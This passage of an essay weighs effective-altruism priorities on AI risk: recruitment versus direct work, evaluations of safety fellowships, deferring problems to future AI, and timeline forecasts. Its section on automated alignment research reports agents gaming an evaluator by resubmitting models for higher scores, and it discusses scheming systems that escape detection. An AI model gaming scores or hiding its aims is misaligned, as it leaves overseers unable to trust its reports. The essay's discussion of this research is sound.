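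The argument therefore depends on how much problems differ. The hundredfold figure comes from comparing typical work on health and social problems in rich countries with the best work on global health, not from comparing AI risks with one another. 80,000 Hours reasons that resources do about 20 times as much good among the world's poorest people, and that choosing the most effective health programmes multiplies this by about five. By contrast, the top three problems on its list, led by loss of control, are nearly tied, so changing their order would gain little.

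Research may be more valuable when it finds a problem that the list has missed. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, but for years its main article on AI dealt mostly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests. When it added AI-enabled power grabs in 2025, it said that so few people were working on them that they might need more people even more urgently than AI takeover does, but that the issue could turn out to be less pressing than it seemed.

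Mistakes in a ranking can also lead people to work on the wrong problems. 80,000 Hours grew partly out of data on health treatments, in which the best were about ten times as cost-effective as the average. The original analysis contained errors that exaggerated the top result, although the best treatments stayed at the top after correction. That data came from randomised trials, which can't be run for an AI takeover. Suppose ten AI problems are equally important, but each estimate could be three times too high or three times too low. The ranking could then show a ninefold gap between the top and bottom problems, and anyone who changed career because of that gap would move to a problem no more important than the one they left.

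### When a recruiter adds more than a worker

The other main argument for meta-level work is that one recruiter can add several workers. This is less certain than it sounds, because some recruits would have joined the field anyway and all of them take time to become useful.

In an invented example, a safety researcher gives up research to recruit full-time and brings in four people. Half of them would have joined the field anyway. Each is 70% as effective as the recruiter, and they start work two years late. T is the number of years in which safety research can still make a difference. Compared with one person who does research throughout, the recruiter adds:

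workers added = 4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × (T − 2) / T

The result is 0.47 of a worker if three years remain, 0.93 if six remain and 1.17 if twelve remain. Recruiting is better only if more than seven years remain, and it never adds more than 1.4 workers. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Years remaining | Half would have come anyway | A quarter would have come anyway | Three-quarters would have come anyway | Half would have come anyway, and the recruiter returns to research after two years |
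|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 0.58 | 2.00 |

If three-quarters of the recruits would have come anyway, the recruiter always does better to stay in research. If the recruiter returns to research after two years, their later work also counts towards the total, and recruiting is the better choice if about three and a half years remain. The choice therefore depends heavily on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and on the recruiter's willingness to stop recruiting.

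The example also assumes that the field has room for the recruits. If each takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone 80% as good, the gain is only a fifth as large, or 0.23 of a worker over twelve years. Training another junior researcher is worth much less if the field is short of supervisors, and finding one experienced research manager might do more good than finding four graduates.

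### What evaluations of training programmes have found

The share of people who would have entered AI safety without a training programme is hard to measure, and most figures on these programmes don't include an estimate. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found provisionally that around 80% still worked in AI safety. This shows that most fellows stay in the field, but not that the fellowships brought them into it, since people who apply for a safety fellowship usually want a safety career already. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which may mean that some couldn't yet get the jobs they were training for.

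Holton and Yagudin, of Arb Research, tried to measure how many people changed course because of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams spend a few weeks on a research project. They looked up the careers of 101 people from three of the camps and surveyed people from all the camps. Their results depend heavily on the method.

| What they counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
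| Plausibly changed career because of the camp, leaving out those who already had research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Answered the survey and called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if the camp changed nobody who didn't answer | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5% to 10%. With about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, the camp would spend $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher. They estimated that a charitable fund pays about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year. On these figures, the camp looks like good value even if more than 90% of its participants would have followed the same path without it.

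One reason for caution is that the camp's organisers commissioned the study and Yagudin had once attended the camp, as the report discloses. The study also didn't assess how good the new researchers' work was, and its cost per researcher leaves out their later salaries. If a university or company pays those salaries, the original funder gets the research at no further cost. But if the same fund has to pay them, each new researcher competes with existing ones for money.

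Surveys of former participants can show how a programme helps, though not how much. MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, surveyed its alumni in 2025. Of 123 respondents, 32 said MATS had increased their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 24 mentioned professional connections. New skills add to the amount of good research, whereas a stronger CV may only change which applicant gets a job. A stronger CV can still make good candidates easier for employers to find.

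The MATS analysis treats its results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Its employment figures are also inconsistent. The table puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations above 80% in every cohort, while the written summary gives 50–80% or more.

Averages can also miss the most valuable outcomes. In an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one former participant wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". It is an AI safety organisation that now employs other researchers. If one person in a hundred founds a similar organisation, that person may account for much of a fellowship's value, and a survey of a few dozen people could easily miss them.

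### Comparing participants with other people

A control group gives a better idea of what would have happened anyway. In an evaluation of its Future Academy fellowship, Impact Academy reported that 92% of fellows had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, compared with 71% of the control group. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the fellowship raised the share by 21 percentage points, and more than three-quarters of the fellows' changes would have happened without it. Both figures come from people's judgements of their own careers, so even the gap may reflect what fellows hoped the programme had done for them.

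Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people before a 2023 conference for effective altruists in Australia and again six months later. Their report, *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, found no behavioural change. But a commenter calculated that a study with groups of 38 and 40 people had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size the survey seemed to show. For an 80% chance, each group would need about 200 people. The study is therefore weak evidence that the conference failed and no evidence that it worked.

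Training programmes could run a better test with records they already keep. For its summer 2026 round, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. Applicants who just missed a place are probably similar to those who just got one. An evaluator could use public career records to follow both groups for 18 months and compare how many work in AI safety. Several programmes could combine their data to make the groups large enough.

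This test would mainly measure the effect on borderline applicants, so it would suit a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places. It would provide less information about the most gifted applicants, who may do the most valuable work afterwards but are also the most likely to find a job without help. The test also would not show whether employers could have hired somebody equally good. An evaluator would have to ask employers who their next choice was.

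Funders are still spending heavily on the basis of modelled estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the figure early and uncertain. Many of the grants concern global health or other causes, so the estimate does not measure reduced AI risk. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

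In the same funding round, Coefficient Giving received 474 applications, having estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40. Many of the strongest came from outside effective altruism, and some were from organisations the funder had not known about. This suggests that funders may know little about the field they are paying to build, and that searching more widely for existing groups may be a cheaper way to expand it than creating new ones.

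### Improving a movement instead of enlarging it

MacAskill thinks that effective altruism should now put more effort into using its people and money well than into acquiring more of them, though he still considers growth extremely valuable. Using them well, in his view, means building a culture in which people move quickly to neglected problems, change their minds when the evidence changes, and care more about whether the movement's ideas are true than about its reputation.

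One of his reasons is that fundraising and recruitment usually take years to produce results, while people who are already involved can change what they work on much sooner. Another is that he expects a large increase in resources. He wrote in October 2025 that rising valuations of AI companies would give hundreds of people substantial sums to donate, totalling billions of dollars. Organisations may also be able to buy AI labour instead of hiring staff.

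More money would make it more valuable to improve how that money is spent. In a hypothetical movement that spends $100 million a year, a strategist who makes all the spending 10% more effective adds as much as a fundraiser who brings in another $10 million. If the budget grows to $1 billion, the fundraiser still adds $10 million, but the strategist's improvement is worth $100 million.

Holton and Yagudin start from a similar model and put more emphasis on growth. They describe a research field's output as a product:

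output = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Allocation measures how well the field matches researchers to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase output by half, as much as going from 1,000 researchers to 1,500. But allocation can't exceed 1. Effort and productivity have limits too, so only the number of researchers can keep growing, as Holton and Yagudin point out.

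These views are compatible if time is short. A limit that would matter over 50 years may not matter over five, especially if many people are working on the wrong things. Someone who thinks the field already allocates its people well, or who expects decades of further work, has more reason to favour growth.

MacAskill argues that people neglect improvement partly because growth is easier to measure. An organisation can count its new members more easily than it can measure how willing existing members are to change their minds. He compares improving a culture to looking after a plant, where one watches for problems and fixes them without relying on targets. This may be good advice, but it makes failure hard to detect. A group could spend years on its culture and have no evidence to show an outsider who doubts that it has improved.

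### AI tools for reasoning and forecasting

MacAskill expects AI to produce new information and arguments faster than people can absorb them, and fears that people will be slow to change their plans. AI tools might help by checking claims, finding weak steps in an argument or estimating what will happen next. They could help many decision-makers at once, without each having to become an expert.

Forecasting tools have an advantage over most meta-level work because evaluators can score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't:

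Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a ministry asks whether a company will release a certain kind of AI model within six months. A tool gives a probability of 80%, and the ministry's staff give 60%. If the company releases the model, the tool scores 0.04 and the staff score 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the tool did better, but a result on one question could easily be luck. The average over several hundred questions would show whether the ministry should trust the tool.

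The test has to use events that haven't happened yet. Past events may be in a language model's training data, so a good score could reflect memorisation instead of forecasting skill. The questions also have to resemble the ones that important decisions depend on. A tool that predicts product launches well might do badly at predicting wars, and nobody can calculate a useful average for existential catastrophes. No short-term test could settle whether the superforecasters or the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were closer to the truth about the risk of extinction.

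To be useful, a forecast also has to change a decision. If the ministry would respond the same way to a probability of 60% or 80%, the tool adds nothing, however good its score. An evaluator could give the tool to some teams and not others, ask all of them to make the same practice decisions, and compare the results. This would cost more than scoring forecasts, but it would test whether the tool improves decisions, which is the benefit people want.

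Some users could do harm with better tools. A system that helps a government spot a coup could also help plotters plan one, and a developer with better forecasts of its rivals might race harder. Tools that check facts or help two sides find an agreement seem safer than tools that improve strategy in general, but even the safer ones would have to be available to more than one side. Funders should therefore consider who will use the tools first.

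### Procedures for decisions during rapid change

MacAskill is also interested in what he calls the "meta" challenge of good deliberation. If AI compresses centuries of technological progress into a few years, governments may have to settle questions about digital minds, new weapons and space in quick succession. He compares this to eleventh-century Europe going through the next thousand years of discoveries in a few years. Its rulers would have had to deal with nuclear weapons before building anything like modern democratic institutions.

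Instead of studying each decision separately, researchers could develop a good procedure that might improve all of them. It would also leave more of the answers to future people who know more than anyone does now. This makes meta-level work attractive to people who accept MacAskill's case for a wide agenda but doubt that today's researchers can predict which laws on space or digital minds will look wise later.

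Some of the questions he proposes to research are fairly practical. One is what event governments should agree to treat as a warning that an intelligence explosion is about to begin and that they need to act. Another is how the United States could credibly promise to share power with other countries if it built superintelligent AI first. If other countries believed the promise, they would have less to lose by coming second, and so less incentive to race and neglect safety.

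That guarantee is difficult because a country with superintelligent AI might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. A treaty that depends on the threat of sanctions would be useless if the leading country could ignore them. Other countries would therefore want some control before the technology exists, such as the power to inspect data centres or veto certain uses. MacAskill proposes studying how countries negotiated the United Nations Charter and agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, though none of those involved giving up so much potential power.

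A fair procedure can also be slow. If every country has a veto, one government can block an urgent safety rule, but a small group that can act alone in an emergency has a reason to declare one. People who design these procedures need to decide which mistakes would be worse, and the answer may be different for shutting down a dangerous AI system than for settling other planets. Research on deliberation can make such choices clearer in advance, but governments still have to adopt the procedures and keep to them.

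### The meta trap

The best-known objection to meta-level work is that it may lead only to more meta-level work. Wildeford (2015), then known as Peter Hurford, named this problem in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. He described "Club Club", an imaginary student society that exists only to recruit members. He worried that effective altruism could end up the same way if recruiters taught every newcomer that recruiting was the best thing to do.

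*EA risks falling into a meta trap* describes a long chain in which a donor pays someone to find mentors, the mentors advise new university groups, the groups recruit students, and the students later give money to effective charities. If any link fails, the donor's money achieves nothing. A hypothetical chain of five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, would have about a 17% chance of working as a whole. To match the average value of a direct donation, it would have to do six times as much good when it worked.

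Wildeford accepts that a long chain can still be the best option, and he funded meta-level work himself. But he thinks each extra step should face more scrutiny. He also wants people in the movement to keep a substantial stake in direct work, and aimed to divide his own donations equally between direct and meta-level work. Keeping that stake would give donors a reason to learn which direct work is best, instead of supporting the movement in general and leaving others to work that out.

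Uncertainty about AI timing makes the trap more serious. Suppose one person recruits another within two years, and each of them recruits one more in the next two. After four years, all four switch to direct work. The table compares their total direct work with that of one person who does direct work from the start.

| When direct work stops being useful | Four people who switch after four years | One person who works directly throughout |
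|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 0 years of direct work | 4 years |
| After 6 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| After 8 years | 16 years | 8 years |

These figures are invented and assume that none of the recruits would have joined anyway. Even under that assumption, the group achieves nothing if it switches to direct work too late. If nobody knows how many years remain, it makes sense for some people to do direct work from the start, and for recruiters to set a date when they will reconsider.

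Stefan Schubert replied in the comments that people are generally biased against meta-level work because direct work has more visible results. He pointed out that before the Scientific Revolution most people did direct work such as growing food, whereas many now work on improving how others do such work, and that this shift accompanied rapid progress. Wildeford found the historical argument interesting but thought effective altruists had the opposite bias and were usually more excited about meta-level work. Both could be right, since effective altruists may differ from the wider population.

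History also supports meta-level work that provides better tools more than it supports recruitment, because better ploughs and scientific methods increased what each worker could do. *Thoughts on the meta trap* applies the term "meta trap" mainly to promoting effective altruism in general, and excludes research on priorities. A researcher who compares AI risks could waste time or reach the wrong answer, but there is little danger that the research will consist only of recruiting more researchers. A course that trains people for a particular job, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, also leads to direct work in far fewer steps than a campaign to attract people to a movement.

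Wildeford did not think the movement was in a meta trap in 2015, and his argument doesn't by itself imply that the movement should do less meta-level work. That also depends on how much it does now. For example, someone who thinks half the money should go to meta-level work should want to increase that funding if the current share is a tenth.

### Weak feedback and self-interest

A recruiter may wait years to learn whether a recruit did anything useful, while an engineer whose safety test fails may find out within a day. The recruiter may also never know what the recruit would have done otherwise. A bad programme can therefore continue for a long time while its staff honestly believe it is working.

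80,000 Hours has acknowledged this problem in its own career advice. In one review, it said it was hard to tell what people would have done without its help, so it put little weight on its estimates of how many careers it had improved. It also tracked time spent on its site and clicks on its job board, which were easier to measure and which it thought led to career changes. It still guessed that its impact per staff member was falling. A drop in clicks can show that a page has stopped working, but a site can get more clicks by advertising popular jobs instead of important ones.

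Organisations can still learn from weak feedback. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had reduced spending on paid digital advertising and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. Organisations can also decide in advance what result would make them stop, such as fewer than one in twenty participants changing career. Direct work on AI risk is also hard to measure, so a funder who rejected every project with weak feedback would have to reject much of AI safety research too.

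Self-interest makes the uncertainty harder to resolve. Organisations that recommend careers in recruitment, advice or research on priorities often do that work themselves, and they gain staff and donors if others think the work is important. 80,000 Hours is one of them, although it no longer includes such work in its ranked list. Training programmes also choose which successful graduates to mention in their fundraising appeals.

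Defenders can reply that people often choose this work because they already believe in it, so their jobs may not be the cause of their views. Safety researchers and diplomats have the same kind of interest in their own fields. But a safety researcher who exaggerates the value of technical work still produces research that can be useful to people with other priorities. If a recruiter exaggerates the value of recruiting, the people who believe it may become recruiters too and spread the error.

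Publishing unfavourable results makes an organisation's claims easier to trust. AI Safety Camp released the study by Holton and Yagudin even though one of its estimates suggested that fewer than one participant in 50 had changed course because of the camp. Internal reviews can help managers decide which programme to cut, but managers are unlikely to conclude that they should close the organisation and do direct work instead. A donor considering that question needs an outside evaluator whose job doesn't depend on the answer.

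## What can be left to later AI systems

Much of the disagreement about priorities is about timing. If people soon have trustworthy AI that is far more capable than they are, it could solve most problems better than anyone can today. Deferral means leaving a problem until such AI can help solve it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out, and then criticises, an argument for leaving problems other than alignment to later AI systems. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and no other problem would matter, while people could use an aligned one to solve everything else. Alignment would therefore be the only problem worth working on now. The argument gives people a reason to put loss of control first even if they think a takeover is unlikely, because AI would soon overtake whatever they achieved on other issues.

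MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, more manual searching will help patients only until it does. They reject the reasoning for other problems, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that in three years AI will start doing 1,000 researcher-years of work a year on some question. Ten people can spend the time before a decision is due either studying the question themselves or preparing data and tools that let AI start three months sooner.

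| When the decision falls | AI work done by then anyway | Added if the ten study the question | Added if the ten prepare for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | None | 20 researcher-years | None |
| After 3 years | None | 30 researcher-years | 250 researcher-years |
| After 4 years | 1,000 researcher-years | 40 researcher-years | 250 researcher-years |

If the decision comes after four years, the ten people's own research adds only 4% to the total, so they might as well leave the question to AI. If it comes after two years, theirs is the only research available. The tests MacAskill and Moorhouse propose help to work out which row a problem belongs in.

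### Problems that arrive before the help does

Some problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them. People could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. They would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive earlier than AI takeover, because a takeover is easier for AI systems that have help from people who already hold some power.

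People can sometimes postpone a problem until better AI can help with it. For example, governments could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give them time to consult better AI about how to share out other star systems.

Waiting increases the total risk if a danger is already present. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up every year, and step risks, such as the creation of superintelligent AI, which come with a single event. Aligned AI could remove many other risks, so each year without it adds to them.

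McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year. On these rough figures, natural disasters are no reason to hurry the development of advanced AI. Engineered pandemics are a much greater danger, and deferring work on them leaves people exposed until later AI systems can help.

### Opportunities that close early

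The best chance to deal with a problem may come before the problem arises, partly because early rules can set precedents. Governments are already forming norms on autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and pointed out that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. This argument is easy to overuse, since almost any new law could become a precedent. It supports early work only where there is reason to think the rule will last.

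Time lags are another reason not to leave some work to later AI systems. AI might draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still need time to negotiate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

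Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligent AI arrives may have taken office well before then. AI researchers have influence now because companies need them, and they could refuse to work for reckless employers. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of them. Suppose two countries are racing and the winner will control everything. Each values a share x of the world's resources at √x, so it values the first half more than the second.

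value of an equal split = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

value of racing = chance of winning × 1

If each country has a 50% chance of winning, both prefer to split the resources equally. Once one country's chance rises above 71%, it prefers racing to an equal split. At 90%, it would want at least 81% of the resources before it agreed to share, and after winning it would have no reason to share anything. The chance of a fair agreement can therefore disappear long before the race ends. This result depends on how countries value resources. If twice the resources were always worth twice as much to them, they would gain nothing from accepting a guaranteed share instead of racing.

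### Making AI help arrive sooner and work better

People can also prepare now to get help from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialist data and writing well-defined questions, so that AI can start on important problems as soon as it is able. Getting help even a few months earlier could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion, and the help could even arrive before the problem does.

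Later AI systems can help only if the people who need them are able and willing to use them. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing rules, arrange secure versions of the models and train staff early. Politicians might still ignore good advice from AI, since they often choose human advisers for their loyalty.

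The character of the AI also matters, because an AI adviser could flatter a leader or encourage them to think again. Developers can decide in advance what a system should do if, for example, a president gives an order that may break the constitution. If developers set good standards early, later and more powerful systems may keep them.

The last question is who gets access to superintelligent advisers. If only the heads of a few companies had them, everyone else would struggle to hold those leaders to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, with limits on dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Open models make those limits harder to enforce, so wider access can reduce the risk of concentrated power while raising the risk of misuse.

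### Six issues under these tests

The table applies the tests to six issues. Someone who thinks aligned AI will solve everything would disagree with every verdict except the first. "Disputed" marks verdicts that people can disagree about even if they accept the tests.

| Issue | Can it wait? | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | People need to solve it before they can trust AI with other problems | Disputed: AI may be able to do much of the research |
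| Power concentration | No | A group could seize power with less capable AI and then control later systems | Not disputed |
| Digital minds | Partly | Companies and legislators may soon set precedents, but AI could help to explain consciousness | Disputed |
| Space governance | Partly | A temporary ban has to come before the first probes, but detailed rules can wait | Disputed |
| Developer races | No | The race happens before trustworthy AI exists, and the leader has less and less reason to make a deal | Not disputed |
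| Prioritisation research | Partly | People have to choose what to work on now, but AI could make later comparisons | Disputed |

MacAskill and Moorhouse include digital minds among the problems that people have only a limited time to influence. Companies have reasons to train AI systems both to seem human and to deny having feelings, so a system's own statements may be poor evidence of whether it has them. This is a reason to study the question early, although temporary rules on digital minds seem more urgent than a theory of consciousness.

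The first claims in space could be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could send ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. They also think that whoever settles a star system could easily defend it. If so, later AI systems could not undo a bad start. A short ban would deal with this, and negotiators could leave the remaining decisions to people with better advice, though they would have to ensure that the ban didn't become permanent by accident.

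MacAskill and Moorhouse don't list prioritisation research, but the same tests apply to it. A student choosing a career this year can't wait three years for an AI adviser, but a comparison that won't affect anyone's decisions before then can be left to later AI systems, provided that they turn out to be good at this kind of research.

### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Whether people can leave research to AI depends on whether AI can do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this in a study at Anthropic. Agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model tried to correct ten faults in smaller AI models:

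- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a disguised harmful request;
- prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
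- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. The evaluator scored each method on three to five tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

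A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit. Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released version, closed 72%.

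For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The AI agents beat the best human method on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

This comparison favours the AI because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The best of many attempts tends to be partly lucky: if 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct. The size of the AI's advantage also depends on the choice of human baseline. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that on deception,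 the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it is bad at noticing.

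The study's most important limitation is that people had already decided what to measure. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier experiment in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, but that problem also had a clear score. AI may soon be able to take over research of this kind. Leaving the rest of alignment research to later AI systems requires that they can also decide what to measure and recognise when a good score is misleading.

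### Independent tests on open-ended research

The same model did much worse on questions without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to powerful computers. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

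Reviewers rejected both AI papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents completed all the engineering, which most researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

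The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. For now, the contrast with Anthropic's study suggests that people should choose the questions and build the tests, while AI searches for methods that pass them. Prioritisation research is closer to the work the agents did badly, since nobody can score a ranking of AI risks against the right answer.

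### Why convincing research could still be wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a more serious problem for deferral. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At each step, researchers estimate the probability that the new system is scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). If the estimate is low enough, they use the system to help align its successor.

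Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely give a new system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Even experts make systematic mistakes when judging how much such evidence proves. AI trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes people notice, so the remaining ones will be harder to find.

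Combining the evidence is also difficult, because papers may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose researchers begin with a 50% belief that a system is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems think, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%. Copies of one AI system share the same training, so their papers are especially likely to share a mistaken assumption.

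Science usually corrects such errors through further experiments, but if an error leads a company to release a dangerous system, there may be no time to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to test AI systems that do research on problems whose answers experts already know, and to develop better ways for people to check work they couldn't do themselves. Human research contains errors too, so the risk of error doesn't rule out using AI. But people can't leave the checking of alignment research to later systems, because they need a way to check it before they can trust those systems.

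### How soon AI could take over

Forecasts of when this might happen have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a higher milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

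The table also includes the AI Futures Project's April forecast, from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and an older forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that McAleese reported.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Metaculus | Artificial general intelligence | 50% chance by 2041 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
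| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the AI Futures Project's update | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress |

The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. An AI system could excel at AI research but be unable to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

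The November forecast followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

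Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecast deserves weight because they have followed the question closely and revised their views in both directions, but it has changed so much within a year that it could change again. People who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think AI will change society gradually will also expect it to take longer before other institutions can rely on AI, even if it transforms AI research first.

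### How timing changes the ranking

If capable AI arrives soon, people can defer more research to it, but they have less time for the work they must finish before then. The table shows how priorities differ depending on whether AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or not until the 2040s.

| Issue | If it happens in 2027 | If it happens in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | More urgent, with a focus on today's models and on checking AI research | Less urgent, since today's models may be a poor guide to later ones |
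| Power concentration | More urgent, mainly through safeguards inside AI companies | Still important, with time for new laws and military rules |
| Digital minds | Temporary protections only | More attractive, since researchers can study consciousness and try out laws |
| Space governance | Urgent, but only a simple temporary ban is realistic | Less urgent, because large-scale settlement is probably further away |
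| Developer races | More urgent, through quick agreements between a few companies or governments | Still important, with time for treaties and inspections |
| Prioritisation research | Useful only for decisions in the next few months | More useful, since many people can still change course |

An early arrival of advanced AI favours direct work over recruitment, but even someone who expects one shouldn't always choose the quickest project. In an invented example, a test for hidden loyalties in AI models does ten units of good whether advanced AI arrives early or late, while a treaty does 30 units if it arrives late and none if it arrives early. The treaty is the better choice unless the chance of an early arrival is above two-thirds, so calling a 2027 arrival "likely" isn't enough to decide between them. Different people can also prepare for different timetables, which protects the field if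 either forecast is wrong.

Some choices make sense on both timetables. Safeguards that stop AI from helping with a coup are useful as soon as developers install them and stay useful as the systems improve. Better methods for checking AI research would help prevent mistakes in 2027 and make it safer to hand over more work to AI in the 2040s. Governments that learn to use secure AI tools now will be better prepared whenever more capable ones arrive.

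Governments can tie agreements to a warning sign chosen in advance rather than to a date. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Rules tied to that point would take effect quickly if progress were fast, but governments would need reliable information from inside AI companies to know when it had been reached.

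## Whether changing the conditions changes the risk

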